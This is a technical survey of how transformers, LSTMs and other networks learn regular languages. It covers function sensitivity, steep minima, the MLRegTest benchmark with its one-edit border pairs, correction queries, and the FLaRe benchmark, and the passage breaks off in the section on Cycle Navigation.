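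They then trained both kinds of network on 1,000 random strings of length 40 with random labels. Two such strings almost never differ in just one position, so the labels don't determine how a network should classify each string's neighbours. Sensitivity rose during training in both. Once the networks fitted every label, the transformers had learned less sensitive functions than the LSTMs, consistently across 15 datasets with 100 trained models each.

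The last comparison used functions with a correct answer. With 30,000 training strings of length 40, LSTMs easily learned parity, while transformers struggled even to fit the training data. When the label was the parity of only four of the 40 positions, transformers generalized well, even with 5 to 20 per cent of the training labels wrong. The LSTMs fitted the training set perfectly but scored close to 50 per cent on new strings.

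These results show only an association between low sensitivity and what transformers learn. Bhattamishra and colleagues say that the low-sensitivity bias does not directly explain the transformers' success on the four-position task. They also report two results against their hypothesis. Transformers and LSTMs performed about equally on variable-length versions of the sparse tasks, and transformers did not consistently learn less sensitive functions than LSTMs on sentiment classification.

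### Steep minima

Chiang and Cholak noticed that a small change to one parameter of their parity transformer greatly increased its loss. Hahn and Rofin proved that something similar must happen in any transformer that computes a highly sensitive function. Such a transformer needs either large weights or strong magnification by layer normalization. For parity, with fixed weights, the required magnification grows with string length. This magnification relies on vectors whose entries are almost equal. A small random change to the weights usually makes the entries less equal, which reduces the magnification and therefore the sensitivity.

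To state this precisely, let $S_{\rho,n}(T)$ be the average squared change in the output of a transformer $T$ when its parameters move a distance $\rho$ in a random direction, with the average taken over all strings of length $n$. Let $L$ be the number of layers and $d$ the width, the number of entries in each vector. If $d > 12L$ and all outputs lie between $-1$ and 1, then

$$\lim_{\rho \to 0}\, \liminf_{n \to \infty} S_{\rho,n}(T) \;\geq\; \liminf_{n \to \infty} \frac{as_n(T)}{2n} \;-\; L\,e^{-\Omega(d)}$$

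The last term is tiny for wide networks. If the outputs are exactly $-1$ or 1, the factor 2 disappears. The length goes to infinity before $\rho$ goes to zero, so the inequality applies to changes of any size, however small, once the strings are long enough.

For parity, the right-hand side is close to 1. A network that always outputs 0, halfway between the two labels, has a squared error of 1. For First, majority and Repeat 01, the average sensitivity divided by $n$ goes to zero, so the inequality gives no useful lower bound.

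Hahn and Rofin trained transformers on parity, majority, First and the mean of the input bits, at lengths from 4 to 30, with ten random starts for each function and length. They discarded runs that failed to fit the function and measured the steepness of the rest by adding noise to the weights. For parity, steepness increased steadily with length. For the other functions, it was orders of magnitude lower and barely increased. Steepness averaged over 39 successful parity runs at length 25 jumped when the loss fell to zero.

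The inequality also holds, on average over random training sets, if the steepness is measured only on training strings, even if no two of them are one flip apart. A network that reaches a flat minimum therefore tends to give neighbouring strings the same answer. Hahn and Rofin tested this on random functions of ten bits, training transformers on 128, 256 or 512 of the 1,024 possible strings. The functions the transformers filled in were less sensitive than the originals, and the gap was larger with fewer training strings.

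The theorem alone does not show that training avoids sensitive functions. It applies to very long strings and to transformers without causal masking, in which every position can attend to every other. It also describes the shape of the loss, not how training moves across it. The conclusion about training requires a further assumption that gradient descent tends to find flat minima, for which there is some evidence but no general proof.

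### Strings that no flip affects

Average sensitivity can hide large differences between strings. *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (Kövér, Butoi and colleagues, 2026) instead counts how many strings have each level of sensitivity. It also requires a margin, meaning that the network's output must be at least $\xi$ to accept and at most $-\xi$ to reject, for some fixed positive $\xi$. This excludes networks that are correct only by a vanishing amount.

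When $\varepsilon$ is above zero, as in ordinary implementations, flipping one symbol in a string of length $n$ changes the output by at most $c/n$, where $c$ depends on the network's design, on $\varepsilon$ and on the range allowed for its parameters. The outputs for a border pair must differ by at least $2\xi$. When $n$ exceeds $c/(2\xi)$, a transformer therefore can't recognize any language that contains some but not all strings of length $n$.

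With $\varepsilon = 0$, magnification has no upper limit, and the proof becomes probabilistic. Very strong magnification requires the variance of some vector to be close to zero, which happens only in a small region of parameter space. For parameters drawn at random from a bounded region, the probability is 1 that the transformer has at least

$$n^{\frac{d-1}{2L}-5}$$

strings of sensitivity zero at every sufficiently large length $n$. A language with fewer such strings is out of reach for almost every choice of parameters once the strings are long enough. Parity and First have none. Majority and Repeat 01 have exponentially many, so the result doesn't exclude them. (It isn't just a matter of low-sensitivity functions being more numerous. A function with coin-toss labels has at least one string of sensitivity zero only about 63 per cent of the time.)

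Kövér and colleagues checked the pattern on randomly initialized transformers at length 100, using 500 networks for each of four initialization schemes. Most strings had sensitivity at or near zero, a stronger skew than the theorem requires. They also trained transformers on 10,000 strings of length 100. On parity, the trained networks had more high-sensitivity strings but never reached the correct value of 100 on every string. On majority and First, every network learned the language perfectly.

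### First is learnable at practical lengths

The result on First conflicts with the theorem only if 100 symbols count as "sufficiently large", and for many networks they don't. For a six-layer transformer of width 512, the theorem guarantees about $n^{37.6}$ zero-sensitivity strings, which is more than the total number of strings, $2^n$, at every length from 2 to 311. The guarantee therefore can't take effect before length 312, and the theorem doesn't specify how much later it does.

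The claim that solutions occupy zero volume in parameter space also depends on unlimited length. In an ordinary transformer, the output varies continuously with the weights, and there are finitely many strings of up to 100 symbols. If one setting of the weights classifies all of them correctly with a positive margin, so do all settings close enough to it. Those settings have positive volume for both parity and First. The reason one is learnable at these lengths and the other is not must be the size of these regions or how easy they are to reach, neither of which the 2026 theorem measures.

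Average sensitivity distinguishes First, where it is 1, from parity, where it is $n$, and steepness also differed between the two at lengths of 30 and below. Bhattamishra and colleagues likewise found that transformers learned functions of a single input bit at lengths up to 700, even when many labels were wrong. Average sensitivity, the older measure, has so far been better than minimum sensitivity at predicting what transformers learn in practice, although minimum sensitivity gives the stronger statement about infinite length.

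### Repeat 01 is sensitive in only a few places

Neither measure predicts that networks will have trouble with Repeat 01. Its average sensitivity is almost zero, and only $n+1$ strings of even length $n$ have nonzero sensitivity.

A preference for low average sensitivity would favour the exact rule over some of the wrong ones. The recognizer described earlier, which accepts any string of length 20 that agrees with 0101… in at least 18 positions, has an average sensitivity of about 0.0065. This is about 170 times that of the exact rule, because many more strings are on the edge of the larger set. A recognizer that rejects every string has an average sensitivity of zero, but it misclassifies every member of the language.

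Hahn and Rofin give a more relevant limit, which holds at each string separately: for $\varepsilon$ above zero, the sensitivity at any string is at most a constant that depends on the weights and $\varepsilon$ but not on the string's length. Recognizing Repeat 01 requires sensitivity $n$ at its member of length $n$. Their sharper bounds don't help because they allow exceptions, up to a fraction $H/n^2$ of all strings for a network with $H$ heads per layer. With four heads per layer and length 20, that allows about 10,000 exceptions, which could include the member and its 20 neighbours.

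Each flip changes the network's output by at most $c/n$, so $k$ flips change it by at most $kc/n$. For the outputs on the member and another string to differ by $2\xi$, the two strings must be at least $2\xi n/c$ flips apart, which is a fixed fraction of the length. With fixed weights and a fixed margin, the bound allows a transformer to separate the member from distant strings at any length, but not from near-misses once the strings are long enough.

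A simple case shows how this could happen. Suppose a head looks for symbols that are wrong for their position, and gives each one a score of 5 and every other symbol a score of 0. The attention that goes to wrong symbols is then:

| Wrong symbols | Length 40 | Length 500 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79% | 23% |
| 10 | 98% | 75% |

A threshold of 50 per cent works perfectly at length 40. At length 500, it still rejects strings with ten wrong symbols but accepts those with one. Raising the scores in proportion to $\log n$, as Chiang and Cholak did, would prevent this error.

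The pattern fits what Butoi and colleagues observed on Repeat 01, where the transformer had trained on at most 40 symbols and its loss on longer strings was highest near one and two edits. But the calculation shows only that such a failure is possible, and checking whether the trained transformer worked this way would require examining its attention weights. The constant $c$ grows exponentially with the size of those weights, so it can be large enough to make the bound too loose to be useful at length 500. The same dilution would also affect First, because a head that attends to the first symbol gives it less weight as the string grows, yet transformers learn First at length 100.

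Random training strings are also more informative for First than for Repeat 01. Half of them are in First, so every example helps to show that the first symbol matters. For Repeat 01, only near-misses show that a single wrong symbol is enough for rejection, and random samples of long strings contain hardly any.

### Recurrent networks

The $1/n$ bound comes from averaging over positions, which recurrent networks don't do. In an RNN, one symbol can change the hidden state for the rest of the string. Parity needs only two states and a switch between them on every 1. Hahn notes that even simple RNNs can compute all regular languages, and Bhattamishra and colleagues' LSTMs handled parity easily at length 40.

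Recurrent networks can change their answers after edits that preserve the label, whereas a transformer that fails on parity keeps its answer after edits that change it. When Bhattamishra and colleagues trained LSTMs on functions that depend on only a few positions, the LSTMs reached 100 per cent accuracy on the training set but fell below 75 per cent on new strings as length increased. This happened even for functions of a single bit, tested at lengths from 100 to 700. The LSTMs that overfitted had learned functions much more sensitive than the correct one. At lengths up to 20, LSTMs and transformers both learned parity and its sparse versions, so the contrast depends on length as well as design.

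### Intermediate steps

A transformer can also avoid the problem by writing intermediate results in a scratchpad. For parity, it writes the parity of the first symbol, then of the first two, and so on. Each step depends only on the previous result and one new symbol, so its sensitivity is at most 2, whatever the length of the string. Hahn and Rofin prove that, for every DFA, if the network writes out the state after each symbol, the sensitivity of each step stays below a constant. They trained a transformer to compute parity this way and found that steepness remained low at lengths of around 300. Anil and colleagues had found in 2022 that transformers learn parity easily with a scratchpad.

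Lower sensitivity may not be the only reason a scratchpad helps with parity. In *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, Frydenlund (2025) studied a task in which a transformer receives the edges of a star-shaped graph in random order, together with the node at the end of one arm, and must write out that arm from the centre. The first step is the hard one, and an earlier conjecture attributed the difficulty to the answer's dependence on a single input symbol. Frydenlund tried to reduce this dependence by naming several nodes of the arm during training, and small graphs became learnable. But naming just one node, chosen at random from the arm, worked better, although the answer still depended on a single symbol. Frydenlund concluded that the change helped by creating shorter versions of the same task, and called the evidence on sensitivity inconclusive. A scratchpad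 for parity lowers the sensitivity of each step, but it also divides the task into small parts, each with its own correct answer to train on.

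## Testing with pairs one edit apart: the MLRegTest benchmark

MLRegTest measures how much accuracy trained networks lose on strings at the border of a language, across 1,800 regular languages and four network designs. Van der Poel and colleagues found that, on strings of the same lengths as the training data, accuracy was about 16 percentage points lower for border strings than for random ones. Accuracy dropped only about 6 points when the random strings were longer.

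### Sixteen classes of rule

The languages differ in what a recognizer must track. The rule "no aa" forbids a substring, which is a stretch of adjacent letters. Other rules concern subsequences, whose letters must appear in order but can be far apart, so any string with two a's contains the subsequence aa. Tier rules apply to the substrings that remain after deleting every letter outside a chosen set, the tier. With the tier {a, e}, daceba reduces to aea.

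Some rules forbid or require such patterns. Others count them or combine them, as in "if the string contains aa, it also contains ab". The accuracies in this table are averages over all the networks and test sets described below.

| Class | Rule | Languages | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL | certain substrings must not appear | 90 | 0.862 |
| coSL | at least one of certain substrings must appear | 90 | 0.855 |
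| SP | certain subsequences must not appear | 90 | 0.816 |
| coSP | at least one of certain subsequences must appear | 90 | 0.813 |
| TSL | as SL, on a tier | 150 | 0.839 |
| TcoSL | as coSL, on a tier | 150 | 0.832 |
| LT | and/or/not conditions on substrings | 90 | 0.855 |
| PT | and/or/not conditions on subsequences | 90 | 0.862 |
| TLT | as LT, on a tier | 150 | 0.834 |
| PLT | and/or/not conditions on patterns with both adjacent and separated letters | 90 | 0.866 |
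| TPLT | as PLT, on a tier | 150 | 0.847 |
| LTT | substrings counted up to a threshold of 2, 3 or 5 | 180 | 0.842 |
| TLTT | as LTT, on a tier | 300 | 0.829 |
| SF | other rules that need no modular counting | 30 | 0.884 |
| Zp | counting modulo a prime, as in parity | 30 | 0.770 |
| Reg | a Zp rule combined with a rule from another class | 30 | 0.781 |

Van der Poel and colleagues started from ten base patterns per class. They varied the alphabet size (4, 16 or 64 letters) and, where the class allows it, the pattern length, tier and threshold. Because the classes overlap (every SL language is also an LT language, for example), the team ran decision algorithms to confirm that each language belongs to its assigned class, but not to any narrower class or any class that only partly overlaps it.

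The benchmark does not use randomly generated automata, which would have been much easier to produce, because most of them are very simple. In trials with up to 20 states and 10 letters, an average of 88 per cent recognized SL languages. The smallest DFA for each of the benchmark's languages has between 2 and 613 states, with a median of 11, compared with at most four for the Tomita grammars.

### Training strings and test sets

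Each language has a training set of 100,000 strings, half of them members, with equal numbers at every length from 20 to 29. Smaller training sets of 10,000 and 1,000 strings are subsets of this one. At each length, every member has the same chance of selection, and so does every non-member.

To draw strings this evenly, the sampler first works backwards through the automaton and counts, for each state, how many accepted strings can still follow. It then picks each symbol in proportion to those counts. In the first version of the paper, from 2023, van der Poel and colleagues instead gave every available symbol the same probability. With an alphabet of 64 letters, two random adjacent letters are aa only once in 4,096 times. When drawing from the language of strings that contain aa, the earlier sampler therefore nearly always approached the end without having written aa and had to write it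 there, so a network could have learned to look only at the last few letters.

There are four test sets per language, each with up to 100,000 strings that don't occur in the training data:

- Short Random: random members and non-members of length 20 to 29.
- Long Random: the same, at lengths 31 to 50.
- Short Adversarial: border pairs whose member has length 20 to 29.
- Long Adversarial: border pairs whose member has length 31 to 50.

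Filling the Short Random set without repeats requires 5,000 distinct unseen members of the language at every length from 20 to 29. Repeat 01 has at most one member per length, so it couldn't be in the benchmark. MLRegTest therefore leaves out very sparse languages, for which random sampling finds almost no near-misses.

### Building border pairs from three machines

To find border pairs, van der Poel and colleagues combine three machines, written $C \circ T \circ A$:

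- $A$ is an automaton that accepts members of the chosen length, except those in the training and development data.
- $T$ is a transducer, a machine that reads one string and writes another. It relates every string to all strings exactly one edit away.
- $C$ is an automaton for the complement of the language.

The combined machine runs $A$, $T$ and $C$ in step. $A$ checks the string that $T$ reads, and $C$ checks the string that $T$ writes. If all three accept, the two strings form a border pair.

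Two states, "unedited" and "edited", are enough for $T$. In either state, it can copy a symbol and stay in that state. From "unedited", it can also make one replacement, insertion or deletion and move to "edited". It accepts only in "edited", so every accepted path contains exactly one edit.

Take "no aa" over the letters a and b, with members of length three. One path reads bab and writes baa:

| Symbol read | Symbol written | State of A | State of T | State of C |
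|---|---|---|---|---|
| start | start | last letter not a | unedited | last letter not a |
| b | b | last letter not a | unedited | last letter not a |
| a | a | last letter a | unedited | last letter a |
| b | a | last letter not a | edited | aa found |

In the last row all three machines accept. If $T$ had copied the final b, it would have ended in "unedited", and $C$ would not have found aa. Following every path gives all the border pairs for members of this length:

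| Member | Non-members one edit away |
|---|---|
| bbb | none |
| abb | aab, aabb |
| bab | aab, baa, baab |
| bba | baa, bbaa |
| aba | aa, aaa, aaba, abaa |

Only five of these 11 pairs contain two strings of the same length, because an edit distance of one allows insertions and deletions as well as substitutions. Stony Brook University's *How Much Does AI Really Understand* (2026), a news article about the benchmark, incorrectly describes the pairs as always equal in length.

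The benchmark weights the combined machine so that every path is equally likely, and draws 5,000 different paths for each length in the short set. The pairs are not quite equally likely, because some have more than one path. For example, the two-state transducer can turn abb into aabb by inserting an a either before or after the existing one, so this pair has two paths. In total, the 11 pairs have 16 paths, and aba appears in 6 of them.

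The method requires an automaton for the complement, which is easy to build for a regular language. Butoi and colleagues point out that the method isn't available for many larger classes of language.

### Accuracy on random strings and border pairs

Van der Poel and colleagues trained a simple RNN, a GRU, an LSTM and a transformer on every language at all three training sizes. They tested each of the resulting 21,600 networks on four test sets, which gave 86,400 accuracy scores.

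| Test set | Simple RNN | GRU | LSTM | Transformer | Plain average of these four | Overall mean as published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short Random | 0.948 | 0.976 | 0.947 | 0.961 | 0.958 | 0.944 |
| Long Random | 0.850 | 0.966 | 0.911 | 0.881 | 0.902 | 0.888 |
| Short Adversarial | 0.714 | 0.845 | 0.748 | 0.758 | 0.766 | 0.781 |
| Long Adversarial | 0.662 | 0.846 | 0.713 | 0.690 | 0.728 | 0.734 |

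The last two columns probably differ because the two sets of published figures weight languages differently. For the overall means, van der Poel and colleagues first averaged within each combination of class and alphabet size, so the 30 Zp languages count as much as the 300 TLTT languages. The architecture figures appear to count each language once. The class means in the earlier table support this explanation. If each class counts equally, they average 0.8367, close to the 0.8368 average of the overall means. If each language counts equally, they average 0.8387, close to the 0.8385 average of the architecture figures.

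Either weighting shows a large drop at the border. Every architecture also did worse on border pairs of the same lengths as the training strings than on random strings up to 50 symbols long. The GRU lost the least at the border, about 13 points on short strings, and longer strings hardly affected it.

Van der Poel and colleagues suggest that classifying border pairs requires more sensitivity to single symbols. But the limits on sensitivity in the previous section apply to transformers, and the other networks had similar drops. Between the two short test sets, the transformer and the LSTM each lost 20 points, and the simple RNN lost 23. Much of the drop at these lengths must therefore have another cause, possibly the training data, which contains random strings of both classes but no deliberately matched pairs.

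The networks did better on short border pairs than on long random strings in two classes, PT and Zp. This is unsurprising for Zp, because random strings are already on the border of a language like parity, so pairing them adds little difficulty. It is less clear why PT shows the same pattern.

### From string accuracy to pair accuracy

An accuracy of 0.781 on border pairs is worse than it may look. Exactly one string in each pair is in the language, so a network that gives both strings in every pair the same answer still scores 50 per cent.

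Let $p_2$ be the share of pairs in which the network classifies both strings correctly, $p_1$ the share in which it gets one right, and $p_0$ the share in which it gets neither. The accuracy is $p_2 + p_1/2$, and the three shares add up to 1, so

$$p_2 = 2 \times \text{accuracy} - 1 + p_0$$

An accuracy of 0.781 means that both strings are classified correctly in 56 to 78 per cent of pairs. The share is 56 per cent if no pair contains two errors, and 78 per cent if every pair with an error contains two. On Long Adversarial, the range is 47 to 73 per cent, and for the simple RNN on that set it is 32 to 66 per cent.

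The true values are probably nearer the lower ends. A network gets both strings wrong only if it rejects the member and accepts the non-member, so the edit must change its answer in the wrong direction. A shortcut more often gives both strings the same answer. The wrong rule for "no aa" described earlier, which rejects any string with two or more a's, never accepts a non-member, so it never gets both wrong. It scores about 86 per cent on border pairs made by replacement, but gets both strings right in only 71.5 per cent of the pairs, the lowest share possible at that accuracy.

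### More training data

The published border scores average over all three training sizes, so they include results from networks trained on only 1,000 strings. Mean accuracy over all four test sets rose from 0.769 with 1,000 training strings to 0.854 with 10,000 and 0.887 with 100,000. Van der Poel and colleagues don't report border scores for each size, but these averages limit what those scores can be.

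With 100,000 strings, the average accuracy was 0.887. Border accuracy was therefore at least 0.774, the value it would have if accuracy on both random sets were perfect. If border accuracy was no higher than random accuracy, it was at most 0.887. The GRU averaged 0.939 at that size, which puts its border accuracy between 0.878 and 0.939 under the same assumption. So 100,000 random examples were not enough for perfect accuracy at the border, though the GRU may have been fairly close.

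GRUs trained on 10,000 strings also did better on average than any other architecture trained on 100,000, scoring 0.934 against 0.901 for the LSTM. They had the fewest parameters, between 13,000 and 15,000, compared with about 550,000 for the LSTMs and 1.1 million for the transformers.

### How secure the GRU's lead is

Each architecture used one set of training settings throughout. Van der Poel and colleagues chose these settings from 192 combinations by average accuracy on 32 of the languages, each with a 16-letter alphabet and 10,000 training strings. They measured accuracy on random development strings, so the chosen settings work well on random strings but not necessarily on strings at the border.

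The chosen learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment to a network's weights, was 0.01 for the GRU and 0.0001 for the other three architectures; no value in between was tested. Training ran for 64 passes through the data in batches of 64 strings, so a network's weights were adjusted only about 1,000 times with the smallest training set, which had 1,000 strings, and about 100,000 times with 100,000 strings. With so few adjustments on the smallest set, the low learning rate may have hurt the other three architectures.

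In the first version of the experiment, van der Poel and colleagues trained five architectures, including a two-layer LSTM, all with a learning rate of 0.00002. The simple RNN ranked first and the GRU fourth. The sampler was also different, so the reversal can't be attributed to the settings alone, but such a large change in ranking is another reason not to conclude that GRUs are inherently better at classifying strings near the border of a language.

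In both versions, accuracy was lower on strings near the language's border. In the first, mean accuracy fell from 0.900 on Short Random to 0.679 on Short Adversarial, and from 0.862 on Long Random to 0.659 on Long Adversarial.

### Which languages were harder

Zp and Reg, the two classes that require counting modulo a number, also came last in both versions. Little else in the ranking was stable. PT rose from fourteenth to third, and TcoSL fell from first to eleventh.

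In the published version, the data for coSL, coSP and TcoSL is the data for SL, SP and TSL with the labels swapped, so the paired classes should be equally difficult. Their mean accuracies still differ by 0.003 to 0.007, so differences of that size between other classes probably mean little.

Rules about substrings were slightly easier than rules about subsequences or tiers, with a mean accuracy of 0.851 against 0.836 and 0.833. This difference was statistically significant for the four architectures together but not for any one of them. (The closing section of van der Poel and colleagues states the opposite result, but their tables and introduction agree that substring rules were easier.)

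The number of states in a language's DFA predicted accuracy poorly, with a correlation of −0.10. The strongest correlation, −0.50, was for GRUs trained on 100,000 strings and tested on short border pairs. Counting rules are an exception to any simple link between size and accuracy, since Zp was the hardest class even though a DFA for parity needs only two states.

Average accuracy rose with alphabet size, from 0.812 with 4 letters to 0.842 with 16 and 0.856 with 64, though the GRU didn't follow this pattern. Alphabet size also changes how much counting a task requires. When the task was to recognise strings with an even number of a's over a 16-letter alphabet, with 1,000 training strings, the GRU scored 99.96 per cent on Long Adversarial and the transformer 80.92 per cent, while the LSTM and simple RNN did no better than chance. But a random 25-letter string from this alphabet has only 1.6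 a's on average, and about 93 per cent of such strings have three or fewer, so a network could classify most of them by telling apart a few small counts. That would help little with binary parity, where on average half the symbols in a random string have to be counted.

### What changes between the random and adversarial sets

In the adversarial sets, members as well as non-members lie at the border. In the three-letter example, a random sampler picks bbb and aba equally often, but the pair sampler never picks bbb and picks aba more often than any other member. The fall in accuracy from random to adversarial sets can therefore come from errors on either class.

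For "no aa" over 64 letters, nearly all random non-members are already one edit from a member, so pairing changes the non-members much less than the members. Over a two-letter alphabet, which MLRegTest doesn't include, pairing would mainly change the non-members.

Separate error rates for members and non-members would show whether networks misclassify one more often than the other. A network's accuracy on border pairs is 0.78 if its only mistakes are accepting 44 per cent of the non-members or rejecting 44 per cent of the members. Van der Poel and colleagues report accuracy because every test set is balanced and accuracy correlates strongly with other measures such as the F-score (0.88). A network's accuracy and F-score on balanced data together determine both error rates, but the published averages don't give the two rates separately.

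A test of near-misses alone would keep the random set's members and replace only its non-members with near-misses. Comparing results on this test and the random set would show how much accuracy networks lose because non-members are close to the language. The adversarial sets instead measure how well a network separates two strings when one edit changes the correct label.

The experiment also trained only one network for each combination of language, architecture and training size. Random initialization probably has little effect on averages over 1,800 languages, but it can skew the scores for individual languages. The transformers had only two layers with two attention heads each, so the results are weak evidence about much larger models.

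### Later use of the benchmark

MLRegTest has not been widely used. The State University of New York's research portal lists three Scopus citations for the paper by van der Poel and colleagues, though Scopus can miss citations from preprints and workshop papers.

In *Benchmarking State-Merging Algorithms for Learning Regular Languages*, published before the final version of MLRegTest, Soubki and Heinz (2023) tested three algorithms designed specifically to learn automata: RPNI, EDSM and ALERGIA. These algorithms build a large automaton from the training strings and then merge states that appear to play the same role. EDSM did best, but all three had lower mean accuracy than the neural networks. The difficulty therefore isn't confined to neural networks, since a method that produces an automaton can still produce the wrong one.

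*A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) divides the counting languages more finely. Its benchmark, StateBench, has four levels of difficulty based on the algebra of regular languages. The first two need no modular counting, the third allows it, and the fourth includes tasks such as tracking arbitrary rearrangements of five objects. MLRegTest's Zp and Reg languages are constructed so that none goes beyond the third level.

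StateBench tests sequences of up to 64,000 state changes, compared with MLRegTest's 50 symbols. Models with recurrent components, trained directly on StateBench data, generalized fully to longer inputs on the first three levels. Transformers failed to do so even on the first level. Counting looks less difficult for recurrent networks in these results than in MLRegTest's, but the two experiments use different architectures and training data, and StateBench increases difficulty through length instead of matched border pairs.

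The hardest challenge in MLRegTest is still classifying strings at a language's border accurately after training on very little data. Jeffrey Heinz, one of the benchmark's creators, told Stony Brook University that succeeding on all the languages with the small training set would be a remarkable accomplishment.

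## Training on near-misses: the FLaRe benchmark and other remedies

The networks in MLRegTest were trained only on random strings and were less accurate on near-misses, so an obvious remedy is to add near-misses to the training data, as Butoi and colleagues did in FLaRe. Simple RNNs and LSTMs learned several languages perfectly, but transformers still failed on strings close to some languages when the strings were much longer than those in training. On one language, every architecture reached the same accuracy and no higher, and adding near-misses didn't help.

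### Learning from a single difference

The idea that near-misses make good teaching examples goes back at least to Winston's 1970 MIT thesis, *Learning structural descriptions from examples*, which described programs that learn concepts from scenes of toy blocks. A near-miss in this sense is a negative example that differs from the program's current description of the concept in one feature.

Suppose an arch has been described so far as two upright blocks, standing apart, with a third block across the top. If a scene labelled "not an arch" differs only in that the uprights touch, the gap must be essential. If the scene differs in three ways, any one of the differences or any combination of them could explain the label, which makes seven possibilities.

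A single edit to a string isolates a difference in the same way, but it doesn't always identify the rule. If the rule is "no aa", changing babab to baaab shows that the middle symbol matters in this string. But the pair also fits the rule "at most two a's", and excluding that rule takes another example, such as ababa, which is in the language and has three a's.

A learner like Winston's also compares the near-miss directly with its current description. In ordinary neural network training, strings arrive in random order with one label each, and nothing links a near-miss to the member it came from.

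### Learning from corrections

Another approach also gives the learner a nearby member of the language. In *Learning Balls of Strings with Correction Queries*, De La Higuera, Becerra Bonache and colleagues (2007) built on Angluin's model, in which a learner asks questions. They argued that in practice there is often nobody who can check a learner's complete proposal, and introduced the correction query instead. The learner submits a string, and the oracle either confirms that it is in the language or returns a member close to it in edit distance. For Repeat 01, the reply to 01101 could be 0101 or 010101.

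They studied balls of strings. The ball with centre $o$ and radius $r$ contains every string within $r$ edits of $o$:

$$B_r(o) = \{\,w : d(o,w) \le r\,\}$$

They proved that balls are not learnable in Angluin's model but are learnable with a linear number of correction queries. Balls of radius zero, which contain only their centre, show why corrections help so much. Suppose the centre is an unknown binary string of length 20 and the learner may propose only balls. An unhelpful oracle can answer each wrong proposal by saying that the proposed centre is not in the language. This answer rules out only one string out of more than a million, as does a "no" to a membership query. A single correction query returns the unknown string, because the language has no other member.

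With a larger radius $r$, correcting a string outside the ball to its nearest member always gives a string on the ball's edge. If the original string is $d > r$ edits from the centre, its nearest member is $d-r$ edits away and so must be $r$ edits from the centre. A membership query would show only that the original string is outside the ball.

De la Higuera and colleagues also tested their algorithm with an oracle that simulated a human expert, and the algorithm coped with approximate corrections. Becerra-Bonache, de la Higuera and colleagues developed the work into a journal article, *Learning Balls of Strings from Edit Corrections* (2008).

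These results apply to a purpose-built algorithm and a narrow class of languages. A ball contains finitely many strings, so Repeat 01 and parity, which are infinite, are not balls. But for regular languages, the shortest-path calculation described earlier finds a string in the language nearest to any given string, so a program that has the language's DFA could answer correction queries exactly.

### How FLaRe makes its negative examples

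FLaRe uses a simpler method that needs only a way to draw members and a way to test membership. For each example, the sampler first chooses a positive or negative label with equal probability. If the label is negative, it proceeds as follows:

1. Half the time, it picks a length uniformly from the allowed range and proposes a uniformly random string of that length.
2. The other half of the time, it draws a member and a number of edits, $K$, and then applies $K$ random edits one after another. Each is an insertion, a replacement or a deletion with equal probability, at a random position, unless it would take the length outside the allowed range.
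3. If the proposed string is in the language, the sampler discards it and starts again from step 1.

$K$ follows a geometric distribution with parameter ½. If it starts at 1, one edit has probability ½, two edits ¼, and so on, so one-edit strings are ½ × ½ = ¼ of all proposals. If $K$ started at 0, half the draws would leave the member unedited, and one-edit strings would be ⅛ of proposals. Butoi and colleagues don't state which version they used, but their results on Cycle Navigation, discussed below, fit a start at 1, so the calculations here assume it.

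For Repeat 01 at lengths up to 40, about 30 per cent of the negatives are then one edit from the language. If every proposal were a uniformly random string, the share would be about 7 per cent, and nearly all of those negatives would be very short.

As with any random edits, $K$ is only an upper bound on the distance to the language. For example, inserting a 1 at the front of 010101, deleting the last symbol and then deleting the first takes three edits, but the result, 01010, is only one edit from the language.

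The sampler also changes a language's average sensitivity. For Repeat 01, the average over all strings is almost zero, but half of FLaRe's examples are members, which have the highest sensitivity. This raises the average to at least 10 over FLaRe's strings of up to 40 symbols, and Butoi and colleagues note that Repeat 01 can count as a high-sensitivity language under this distribution.

FLaRe doesn't supply border pairs, because the member that the sampler edits need not appear in the training set. It almost certainly does for Repeat 01, which has only 21 members of up to 40 symbols, but it almost never does for a long parity string. The sampler also discards edited strings that remain in the language, although they would show which edits keep a string in the language.

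Discarding members becomes slow when nearly every string is a member. For "no aa" over 64 letters at length 25, the sampler would draw roughly 300 proposals for each negative it kept. Butoi and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and chose languages that avoid it.

### Accuracy on strings of up to 500 symbols

FLaRe has 18 languages. Seven are regular, and no DFA can recognize the other eleven, which include majority and binary addition. For each language, Butoi and colleagues trained simple RNNs, LSTMs and transformers on the same 10,000 strings of at most 40 symbols. Every network had five layers and about 64,000 parameters. The test set had 5,010 strings of up to 500 symbols, generated by the same method.

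They ran the experiment with two validation sets, which they used to decide when to lower the learning rate, when to stop training and which version of a network to keep. One contained strings of up to 40 symbols and the other strings of up to 80. For each validation set and architecture, they trained 40 networks, ten with each of four training objectives.

| Language | Transformer, mean | Simple RNN, mean | LSTM, mean | Transformer, best | Simple RNN, best | LSTM, best |
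|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat 01 | 0.72 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Parity | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| First | 0.98 | 0.80 | 0.94 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Dyck-(2,3) | 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.82 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Cycle Navigation | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.93 |

The means are over ten runs with the short validation set and the objective that did best on the test set. The best scores are the highest among the 40 networks with the longer validation set. Because the results in both columns were selected by test-set performance, they show what an architecture can reach more than what someone training a single network should expect.

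Distance to the language doesn't explain the differences between these rows. Every non-member of First or parity is one edit from its language. For First, changing the initial 0 to a 1 is enough. Yet transformers learned First almost perfectly and did little better than chance on parity, as the work on sensitivity predicts.

Even the transformers' 56 per cent on parity may overstate what they learned. To draw a member, FLaRe's sampler walks through the DFA, choosing among the available moves with equal probability and counting "stop here" as an extra move in an accepting state. For a fixed length, this slightly favours strings that spend more time in the non-accepting state. As a result, long members contain about 48 per cent 1s, compared with 50 per cent in uniformly random strings. A rule that accepts strings with fewer than 49 per cent 1s would score about 55 per cent on the long test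 without computing parity. The edited negatives make this rule less accurate, because they have nearly the same share of 1s as the members. It is unknown whether any transformer used this cue.

### Cycle Navigation: 93 per cent without tracking the position

A string in Cycle Navigation lists moves around a ring of five positions, numbered 0 to 4, and ends with the position reached. The symbols `>`, `<` and `=` mean right, left and stay, and the walk starts at 0. So `>>=<>2` is in the language and `>>=<>3` is not. A DFA only needs to track the current position until it reads the digit, then check that the string ends after it.

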